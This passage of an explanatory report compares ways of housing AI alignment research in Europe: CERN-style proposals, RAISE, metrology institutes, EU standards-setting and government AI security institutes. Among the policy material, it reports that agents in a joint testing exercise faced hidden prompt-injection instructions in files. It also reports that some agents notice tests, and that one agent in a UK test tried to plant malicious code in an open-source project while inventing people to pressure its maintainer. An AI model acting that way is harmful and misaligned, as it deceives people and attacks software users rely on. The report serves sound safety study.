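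In Tübingen, the institute gives the group leaders an institutional home, nearby colleagues and freedom to choose their questions, while the five researchers depend on a fixed-term grant with a list of promised results, much like an NIH grant. If the first year shows that test awareness is the wrong problem, the group leaders can move to another question more easily than they can redirect the project.

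The case shows that an existing basic-science institute can add alignment groups quickly, since nobody had to found a new organisation or build a data centre. Five researchers can study one problem well, but they are too few to cover a field.

### A treaty and a shared machine

Max Planck institutes suit work that a director and a few dozen people can do. Europe uses CERN for research that needs equipment no single country wants to pay for. Twelve countries founded it by treaty in 1954, and it now has 25 member states.

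Each member state pays a share of CERN's budget based on its national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total. Each country has one vote on CERN's council, regardless of its contribution, and sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. Most decisions need a simple majority. An analysis by Chatham House, a London think tank, credits this structure with protecting CERN from capture by special interests and from abuse by any single member.

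CERN's staff build and run the accelerators, but most of the physicists who use them work for universities elsewhere. Teams from those universities propose experiments, committees of scientists choose among the proposals, and the teams build much of the detector equipment. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

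The obvious equivalent of CERN's accelerator for alignment research is a large data centre, but researchers would have nothing to study there without a model. The institute would have to train its own frontier models or persuade companies to share theirs.

Chatham House describes an institute that would concentrate on safety research and use its standing as an intergovernmental body to negotiate access to companies' models for researchers from many countries. It would then depend on laboratories to share information they want to keep private. The institute could instead build its own models, but that is far more expensive and would make it a different kind of institution.

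### Two plans for a "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, is the most detailed plan. It proposes building an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

One of the institution's two tracks would copy ARPA, the American defence research agency. A programme director would get a budget, choose teams at universities and companies across Europe, and have five to seven years to reach an ambitious goal. Directors would first have to defend their plan during a three-month trial period. They would have much of a Max Planck director's freedom, but with a deadline and a target. The Centre for Future Generations would accept a success rate of around 10%, because it expects a few large successes to make up for the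 failures.

The other track would be in-house teams at a central site. They would do work that needs secrecy, such as research on cyberattacks, and work that needs a large team to stay together, such as training a big model. The Centre for Future Generations' earlier report, *CERN for AI*, proposed a single hub for staff and between one and five separate computing sites.

At least a quarter of spending on staff and computing would go to foundational research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), systems with mathematical guarantees on their outputs, and more reliable reasoning. Without this minimum, the think tank expects money to drift towards projects that produce quick results. A quarter of €30 billion over three years is €2.5 billion a year, more than the Max Planck Society's entire annual base funding.

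The plan departs from CERN in several ways. Companies could contribute money and get rights to some results. Political representatives of the member countries would control the board, with advice from two expert boards, because the Centre for Future Generations thinks open political control is better than hidden influence. The institution would publish its models only while that seemed safe. It would license more dangerous models to selected companies and allow access to the most dangerous only through its own servers.

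Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and want something much closer to the original CERN. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they attribute CERN's success to six features: a binding treaty, public money only, a political and a scientific delegate from each country, stable funding over decades, a single main site, and visiting researchers who take what they learn back home. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from CESAER, an association of technical universities, traces their principles to a report that CAIRNE published in December 2025.

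The Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and the physicist Pierluigi Contucci made a similar appeal, gathering scholars in Bologna to call for a public European research centre. In their manifesto, they ask for a compact institution built on people and theory, as Tremolada reported in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

Hoos's centre is attractive for alignment research because public money would keep companies from buying influence, and a single site would let theorists talk every day. But Hoos and Irgens argue for it on grounds of technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to develop AI without depending on American companies. AI safety is not part of their argument. A treaty written to secure technological sovereignty could create an excellent AI institute that employs no alignment researchers.

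### What RAISE became

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The Commission followed with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which its 2025 strategy, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, describes as a "virtual institute". RAISE coordinates computing power, data, talent and grants across existing institutions and has no central laboratory.

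RAISE aims to improve AI itself and to help scientists in other fields use it. The strategy includes basic research on the limitations of AI and a commitment to ensure "robust, safe and trustworthy AI development". This is broad enough to include alignment research, but most of the money has gone to other work.

The pilot started in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, about as much money as Resolution had at its start. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) listed planned grants for AI models in fields such as materials science and climate, laboratory automation, research networks and doctoral training. None of the listed grants was for safety research.

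Horizon Europe is due to contribute a larger sum, up to €600 million, to AI gigafactories (planned data centres for training large models) in return for dedicated access for researchers and startups, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). But member states and companies will allocate more than 83% of the gigafactories' capacity, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*.

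ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) shows that RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026 and was recruiting scientists for its academic advisory board. In October the Commission launched a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge help, much of it in kind. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the publisher Elsevier were among the first to sign up. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) also reported three new online platforms and a partnership that brings CERN itself into the effort as a user of AI, in which it and Mistral will build a large AI model for physics.

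| | Legal basis | Money | Location | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CERN** | Treaty | Member states, by national income | One main site | A political and a scientific delegate per country |
| **Two-track blueprint** | EU law | EU, countries and companies | Central hub, computing sites and a network | Political representatives with expert advisers |
| **Hoos's single centre** | Treaty | Public only | One site | A political and a scientific delegate per country |
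| **RAISE pilot** | EU funding programmes | EU grants, plus pledges from companies and foundations | No physical institute | Commission, with an advisory board |

Hoos and Irgens say the Commission has taken their term and changed its meaning. They have a point, because RAISE lacks most of the features they credit for CERN's success. The Centre for Future Generations objects more specifically that RAISE is trying to support academics, drive innovation and build up frontier AI at the same time, and that each of these aims needs a different organisation.

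In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations asked the Commission to have RAISE host a physical research hub that would start with trustworthiness. The Commission chose a network instead. Networks are easier to agree on because every country can have a part, but they don't give an alignment group the long appointments or the engineers it needs.

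### Could a treaty body arrive in time?

The most common objection to copying CERN is that it would take too long. CERN's treaty took effect four years after the first resolution, at a UNESCO conference in 1950. The Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator, took about a decade to build. If very capable AI systems arrive within a few years, an institute set up on that schedule would open too late.

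There are three replies, of varying strength. Chatham House notes that data centres are modular, so an operator can install processors in batches and start using them, while a half-built accelerator is useless. This is right, but it only deals with the hardware.

The Centre for Future Generations wants to avoid a treaty altogether. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a legal form under EU law for partnerships between public bodies and companies. Its example is EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which began work in 2018, ten months after the Commission proposed it. But a quick start may mean little if a government institute can't hire. In their report on 2023, the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff and serious trouble recruiting specialists. The think tank, perhaps rightly, blames hiring restrictions that EuroHPC imposed on itself and says a new body could avoid them.

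CERN's founding countries set up a provisional council in 1952, which chose Geneva as the site and started designing an accelerator. Builders broke ground in May 1954, four months before the treaty establishing CERN took effect. Governments that want an alignment institute could likewise fund a provisional one while they negotiate a treaty. Researchers could start on rented computing power, as the Centre for Future Generations suggests for RAISE.

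RAISE has been slow even though it avoided a treaty. Sixteen months passed between von der Leyen's promise and the launch of the pilot, and Science|Business reported that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, told the publication that Horizon Europe projects then under way dated from before ChatGPT and had little freedom to change course. Howard Hughes, by contrast, lets its investigators change direction. For alignment, inflexible projects are a worse problem than a late start, because an institute that opens late can still work on current problems if its researchers are free to choose them.

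### What the computers would cost

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU's existing AI factories, which are smaller than the planned gigafactories, can each spend at most €400 million on computing. In early 2025 that bought about 5,000 of Nvidia's best processors, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. At the same price, €25 billion would buy a little over 300,000 of them.

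That cluster would have been competitive when the plan came out, but it would not have stayed competitive. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the plan's three-year budget. AI processors last about four years, so replacing €25 billion of equipment would cost around €6 billion a year. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that the initial money can't sustain the institution, and calls for long commitments like those of CERN's members, who must stay for at least seven years.

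It also argues that money matters less than it seems. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a strong model with far fewer resources than its American rivals, and new training methods seemed to give newcomers a chance. This is a weak basis for a €30 billion plan, because cheaper methods also help the companies with the most processors. The think tank itself says in its submission on RAISE that DeepSeek's efficiency gains still required infrastructure worth billions.

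A better reply to the cost objection is that it applies to training a frontier model, which most alignment research doesn't require an institute to do. Dividing Max Planck's €2 billion in annual base funding by 80 institutes gives an average of about €25 million each. Three years of such an institute would cost about €75 million, or one four-hundredth of the low estimate for a CERN for AI. Computing would raise the real figure, but even ten times as much would be one-fortieth of that estimate.

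The cheap institute would still have to get frontier models from somebody else. Chatham House suggests that some interpretability research may not need the latest models, and the researchers in Tübingen could make good progress with open-weight ones. But to study how a frontier model's training shaped its goals, an institute would have to pay for a model or ask a company for access.

### From safety to competitiveness

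The strongest reason for doubt is that governments might found an institute to make AI safe and then use it to make their industries competitive. The two aims overlap, because hospitals and factories want systems they can rely on, and the Centre for Future Generations argues that European companies would adopt AI faster if they trusted it more.

But such customers, like Fraunhofer's, will pay to reduce visible errors and have little reason to pay for research on deception. An institute that tries to increase adoption would therefore tend to choose reliability research over alignment research, even if all its staff wanted AI to be safe.

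The 25% minimum is meant to prevent this and is better than a general promise, but foundational research is a broad category. It includes reducing a model's factual errors, so the institution could meet the minimum without studying deception or loss of control. The think tank's submission on RAISE also expects most of the work to shift to applications once researchers have dealt with trustworthiness. A board of national governments waiting for economic benefits would be tempted to decide too early that this had happened.

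Training its own frontier models would add to the pressure, because the institution would then have a release schedule, licence income and rivals. These are among the reasons for wanting alignment research outside the frontier laboratories. Public ownership would remove the shareholders, but the institution would still be competing with other developers. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a Mission Alignment Board of independent experts, protection for whistleblowers and public safety assessments as safeguards. These would help outsiders notice a change of direction, but they wouldn't stop one that the member governments wanted, because the governments would have the final say.

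In the case of RAISE, for example, the strategy referred to safe AI that respects human values, while the launch announcement put more weight on competitiveness and technological sovereignty. RAISE has a working group on trustworthy AI, but RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* defines the group's task as protecting openness, integrity and reproducibility in scientific research. That task is worthwhile, but it has little to do with whether an AI pursues the goals people gave it.

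Supporters of a large institution can fairly answer that nobody will spend €30 billion on safety alone, and that a quarter of a huge budget is worth more than all of a small one. This argument holds only if the quarter goes to alignment. To make sure of that, a founder could write alignment into the institute's statutes, count only alignment research towards the minimum, and require outside scientists to publish an account of what the money paid for. A separate institute of Max Planck size would be simpler, since it would have no applied programmes to compete with and would cost too little to need an economic justification.

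## Standards and metrology bodies

Measurement requires methods to stay more stable than a Max Planck director is obliged to keep them. National metrology institutes keep measurements stable for decades and check that they agree with other countries' measurements. Examples are Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE).

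People often confuse these institutes with standards committees, partly because both produce "standards". Metrologists use the word for a device or procedure that realises a unit, such as an atomic clock, while committees use it for a document. CEN and CENELEC are European associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has no laboratories and writes documents that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. PTB has many laboratories but doesn't decide what AI companies must do.

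| | Legal form | Main sources of money | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PTB** | Federal agency | Federal budget | Economics ministry |
| **NPL** | State-owned company | Government measurement programme and paying customers | Science ministry |
| **LNE** | State-owned commercial establishment | Paying customers and a state grant for metrology | Industry ministry |
| **CEN and CENELEC** | Private non-profit associations | Fees from national standards bodies and EU grants | The national standards bodies |

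PTB has the best protection from clients, because the government pays for most of its work. LNE sells a lot of testing and certification, so part of it resembles a contract research institute. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write their standards. Employers usually do, which affects who can afford to take part.

### How laboratories find out that they disagree

Metrologists start by defining the quantity they want to measure. "The length of a steel bar" is too vague because steel expands when it warms, so laboratories state the length at 20°C. An AI agent's success rate needs a much longer definition that specifies the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and what counts as success.

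A measurement also needs a stated uncertainty, a range around the result that should contain the true value with a given confidence, usually about 95%. To calculate it, a laboratory lists every source of error it can think of, estimates the size of each and combines the estimates.

Traceability connects a measurement to a reference through a documented chain of calibrations. For example, a technician checks a pharmacy's scale with a set of weights. A calibration laboratory has checked those weights against better ones, which PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, has checked against its own. Each step adds some uncertainty, which is documented, so anyone with the paperwork can work out how far the pharmacy's gram might be from the official one.

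The institutes also check each other. In 1999 their directors signed the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). Each institute declares what it can measure and how accurately, and experts from other institutes review the claim. In a key comparison, one institute sends an object round the others, and each measures it without knowing the others' results. The organiser then calculates a reference value and publishes how far each institute was from it. The institutes can therefore rely on each other's measurements, so a manufacturer with a certificate from NPL doesn't need PTB to repeat the work.

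To compare two results, metrologists often use the score

$$E_n = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the results and $U_1$ and $U_2$ their uncertainties at 95% confidence. An absolute value above 1 signals that the laboratories disagree by more than their uncertainties can comfortably explain.

Suppose one laboratory measures an AI agent's success rate as 62 ± 5% and another gets 50 ± 6%. Then

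$$E_n = \frac{62 - 50}{\sqrt{5^2 + 6^2}} = \frac{12}{7.8} \approx 1.5$$

If both laboratories had measured the same thing and stated their uncertainties correctly, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 comparisons. It is much more likely that they measured different things or that at least one of them misstated its uncertainty.

The laboratories may have measured different things. One may have given the agent more time or better tools, or the developer may have updated the model between the two tests. The laboratories may also have scored the same behaviour differently, for example if one used human graders and the other an AI model.

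The laboratories may also have understated their uncertainties. An uncertainty of ±5 points is about what 360 independent attempts would give. A laboratory that runs 40 tasks ten times each has 400 attempts, but they aren't independent, because an agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. Those 400 attempts therefore give a much less precise estimate of how well the agent does on tasks of this kind in general than 400 different tasks would. If the true uncertainties were twice as large as stated, $E_n$ would fall to 0.77 and there would be no sign of disagreement.

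The laboratories can narrow down the cause by exchanging materials. If each scores the other's transcripts and the gap disappears, the scoring caused it. If the gap remains, they can run the agent again with identical tools and budgets.

A low $E_n$ isn't proof of good work either, since a laboratory can always get one by stating a huge uncertainty. This is one reason the institutes review each other's claims.

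### What metrology institutes have tried on AI

The Mutual Recognition Arrangement covers physical and chemical quantities, such as mass and the concentration of a substance. It has no category for how AI models behave, but several institutes already work on AI.

LNE has evaluated AI systems since 2008, starting with language and speech processing. It also certifies companies' AI development processes and is one of the bodies that make up INESIA, the French AI security institute. NPL studies how to attach uncertainties to the outputs of machine-learning systems. It also runs the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and the British standards body BSI, to help more people take part in standards work.

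PTB has concentrated on medicine. In 2020 it released PTB-XL, a collection of almost 22,000 electrocardiograms with diagnoses. It includes a recommended split into training and test data, so research groups that use the split can compare their scores.

PTB researchers have also tested explanation methods, which are supposed to show which inputs matter to a model's decision. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and a second records only the noise, $x_2 = n$. A good model will compute $x_1 - x_2$, which is the signal. Many popular explanation methods mark $x_2$ as important, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the signal.

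Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who took $x_2$ for a symptom would be misled, but an engineer debugging the model would want to know that it uses $x_2$. Nobody can judge whether such a method is accurate until someone defines what it should measure. Interpretability research on frontier models has the same problem, so a metrology institute could help alignment research by developing these definitions.

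In the United States, NIST is part of the Commerce Department and gets most of its money from Congress. Its AI centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. CAISI works on standards and also evaluates models itself. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof that American AI dominates. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it gave foreign readers a reason to want another country's institute to repeat them.

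### The joint testing exercises

Government AI institutes have begun to test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group's earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on measurement at a December meeting in San Diego, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

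According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first two joint testing exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part.

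One half of the third exercise, led by Singapore, dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Humans and two AI judges then marked each attempt pass or fail.

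Human graders passed one agent on an average of 46% of the tasks and the other on 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because the marking scheme mixed safety with competence. In one group of innocent tasks, an agent failed if it did something harmful, but also if it refused to help or couldn't operate its tools, so an incompetent agent could score as badly as a dangerous one. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task, which would essentially define what is being measured more clearly.

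Depending on the language, the larger AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of attempts, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Some judges passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while the humans counted the partial compliance as a failure. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In the example with an $E_n$ of 1.5, a lenient AI judge in one laboratory could easily explain the whole 12-point gap.

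The human marks weren't a firm reference either. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and some were quicker than others to declare an attempt impossible to judge. As a result, nobody could properly calibrate the AI judges as measuring instruments.

The results came from one run per combination of model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, sampling error alone gives an uncertainty of about ±8 points. Seah and colleagues rightly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

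The other half, led by the UK, was closer to what a metrology institute does. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on CAISI's version of Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and on Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. They first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time to see how much the success rate moved.

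Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The first model also ran out of its computing allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the allowance hardly helped, because the model was using it on unproductive approaches. Five attempts per task reduced the uncertainty almost as much as ten did.

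The choice of benchmark mattered most, which is unsurprising because Cybench is much harder than Intercode. No single number can therefore describe how good a model is at hacking. A laboratory has to say which tasks it used, just as it has to give a steel bar's temperature when it reports the bar's length.

This is the start of an uncertainty budget, the list of error sources that a metrologist draws up for any measurement. A next step would be a true key comparison, in which each institute tests the same model without seeing the others' results and then publishes its $E_n$ scores. Open-weight models suit this well because every institute can download an identical copy that nobody can change during the comparison.

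### Is the science too young for standards?

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that outsiders are ready to audit AI companies against standards for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of this risk "nascent". There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine its overseers. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. It is also hard to bound the risk, even for the next few months, because AI systems that improve AI could suddenly become far more capable.

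An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and Cotra thinks the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants the industry to have shared, enforced standards eventually. In the meantime, she wants outsiders to form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the companies could join the debate, and everybody could see which evaluators are good.

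One reply is that measurement institutes don't have to wait for a field to mature, because they help it settle what to measure. PTB's predecessor had no finished theory to audit against in the 1890s, when its physicists carefully measured the radiation from hot bodies to develop a better standard for the brightness of lamps. The existing theory didn't fit their data, and in 1900 Max Planck found a formula that did, which was the start of quantum physics.

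NIST's tests of face recognition are a more recent case. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they can't see in advance. It reports how often the software matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some demographic groups than in others. Clear definitions of these error rates let buyers and critics argue about the same numbers.

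Each example had an advantage that research on loss of control lacks. NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, but nobody has a collection of frontier models labelled by whether they would try to seize control. A hot body also behaves the same when a physicist measures it, while some AI agents notice that they are in a test. In the joint exercise, for example, one agent helped to fake an identity and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly.

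Metrologists could start with quantities whose values are already known. Chemists check their instruments with reference materials, which are samples of known composition. The nearest equivalent in alignment is a model organism, an AI model whose makers know which fault they trained into it. An institute could send different laboratories several models, some with a hidden fault and some without, and compare how many faults each laboratory finds and how many false alarms it raises. The test could help laboratories find weaknesses in their methods, though one that did well might still miss a fault that arose naturally, since it could look very different from a deliberate one.

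Cotra is right about auditing. A certificate that a model poses an acceptable risk of loss of control would be worth little today, because no measurement could back it up. The reply is right that metrologists could still contribute, and much of what they do is close to what she asks for. For instance, publishing an uncertainty budget is a form of evidence transparency. Metrologists might even ask for more transparency. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, which a second laboratory would need to repeat the work. Cotra mentions limited capacity and the need to protect companies' intellectual property as obstacles to full transparency.

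An institute of this kind would need researchers to invent tests as well as people to maintain them. Unlike a physical standard such as the kilogram, an AI test loses its value once the answers get into training data or models become too capable for it. The institute could keep its definitions and how it states uncertainty stable while replacing the tasks, as long as it ran the old and new tasks side by side for a while to link the scores.

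### Who writes Europe's AI standards

JTC 21 became important because the AI Act leaves much of the detail to standards. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to manage risks properly but doesn't define exactly what that involves. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that do. When they finish a standard, the Commission checks it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

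Companies have a strong interest in what these documents require. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who claimed to take part in JTC 21, many of them on LinkedIn. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for corporations or consultancies, 23 (16%) for universities or think tanks and 13 (9%) for civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. The campaign group argues that such companies use their numbers to push for weak standards.

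A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can also offer their internal policies as the first draft of a standard, which gives them influence before any vote.

The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was in the majority, but defended this as natural for highly technical documents. A year later its position had changed. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

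Neither count is reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory could find only those of the committee's hundreds of experts who advertise their involvement. The questionnaire's "independents" may include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would probably have counted with industry. The Commission says it has no official figures and that the committee's online platform doesn't show experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other.

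A head count wouldn't measure influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management standards. Trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for such participation, but the sums are modest. The European consumer group ANEC gets about €1.4 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

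Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. In November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration by the Commission, but she asked it to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Five years to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission made its first formal request for standards in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025 but had been delayed to 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

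The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, more than five years after JTC 21 began. By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards are meant to support. The new deadlines for high-risk systems are December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

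Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. He also describes heated disputes about working methods and participation. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, a published international standard on AI management, couldn't cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

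A small drafting group can finish sooner, but it gives outsiders even less chance to take part. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more of a role, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw go further, arguing that the Commission should take charge of politically contested digital standards itself by issuing what EU law calls common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act already allows this, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

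For alignment, the standards' scope matters more than their delay. EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its quality management, but a company can follow good procedures and still produce a model that deceives people. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce outcomes. The Commission's request is also limited to high-risk systems, so JTC 21 isn't writing these standards specifically for frontier models.

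Alignment researchers who joined a committee like this would spend much of their time negotiating over other people's methods, and could probably do more by developing methods good enough to standardise. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should include reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. Nobody yet has such a test for whether a frontier model is deceiving its overseers, and a committee can't create one by consensus.

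## Government AI security institutes

Governments have founded AI security institutes partly to invent tests that standards committees might later write into standards. These institutes draw on all three older kinds of institute. They are publicly funded, like Max Planck institutes. They test AI models for the companies that build them, as a contract research institute might, although taxpayers pay for the work. Like metrology institutes, they also work on methods that other countries can use. The UK set up the first one in November 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

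### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is part of the government, so ministers can change its purpose without asking Parliament. They did this in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

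The institute seems to be moving closer to the prime minister, who reorganised the centre of government in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now writes from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In September the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung as the institute's new vice-chair. She also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security.

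*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK institute's funding at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but didn't specify the period. If spread over three years, this would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. The same package paid for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. So a public body can also rely on in-kind support from frontier laboratories.

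The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including some senior staff who used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its work has three parts.

**Testing** is the institute's best-known activity. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The institute also tracks how fast models improve. In results from May 2026, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase per year. In another comparison, two leading open-weight models were as good at such tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. This is encouraging for researchers who have access only to open-weight models, though the comparison covered only hacking.

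The UK AI Security Institute does in-house research on safeguards, alignment and control. Control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it pursued the wrong goals. The institute also builds tools for other researchers. Independent evaluators and several other government institutes now use Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. In June 2026 the institute released a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, along with more of the software behind its tests.

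The institute funds outside research through grants, most notably through the Alignment Project. The grants let it support mathematicians and other theorists who would be unlikely to join a ministry.

An institute benefits from doing testing, research and grant-making together. Testers see the faults of new models early and can tell the researchers, while grants can fund work on subjects that the institute lacks the staff to study. But urgent tests compete with slow research for the same people, and a minister worried about cyberattacks will probably want the tests first.

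In July 2026 the institute had an accident of its own during a cybersecurity test. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access, and nobody was monitoring them as they worked. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, as Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. The institute's staff discovered this, stopped the tests and published an account.

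In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) promised tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and stronger isolation of the agents. He also thought that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at companies. That is embarrassing for an institute that studies how to keep AI under control. Wählisch sensibly wants Germany's new institute to have an independent process for reviewing its own serious incidents.

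The UK institute has no legal power over AI companies, so it can't make them hand over a model or delay a release if it finds something alarming. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and in autumn 2026 a White House request was enough to interrupt the institute's early access for 17 days.

### Germany starts inside two regulators

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found a German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), more than two years after Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul in favour of such institutes. By early August a small "nucleus" was at work inside two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which handles safety. The government plans to expand the institute in a second phase.

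Using existing authorities is a quick way to start, but DE-AISI is supposed to have a purely non-regulatory mandate, and both the BNetzA and the BSI can take enforcement action. The BNetzA is central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and the BSI has its own powers in information security.

Pralle and colleagues explain that a laboratory might not find this reassuring, because it could be volunteering evidence against itself by letting DE-AISI test an unreleased model. If the testers found a serious weakness and the BNetzA learned of it, the BNetzA could ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models, provided that this was necessary for the BNetzA's own supervision. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that DE-AISI should share only general findings with the two authorities, and nothing confidential about a particular developer.

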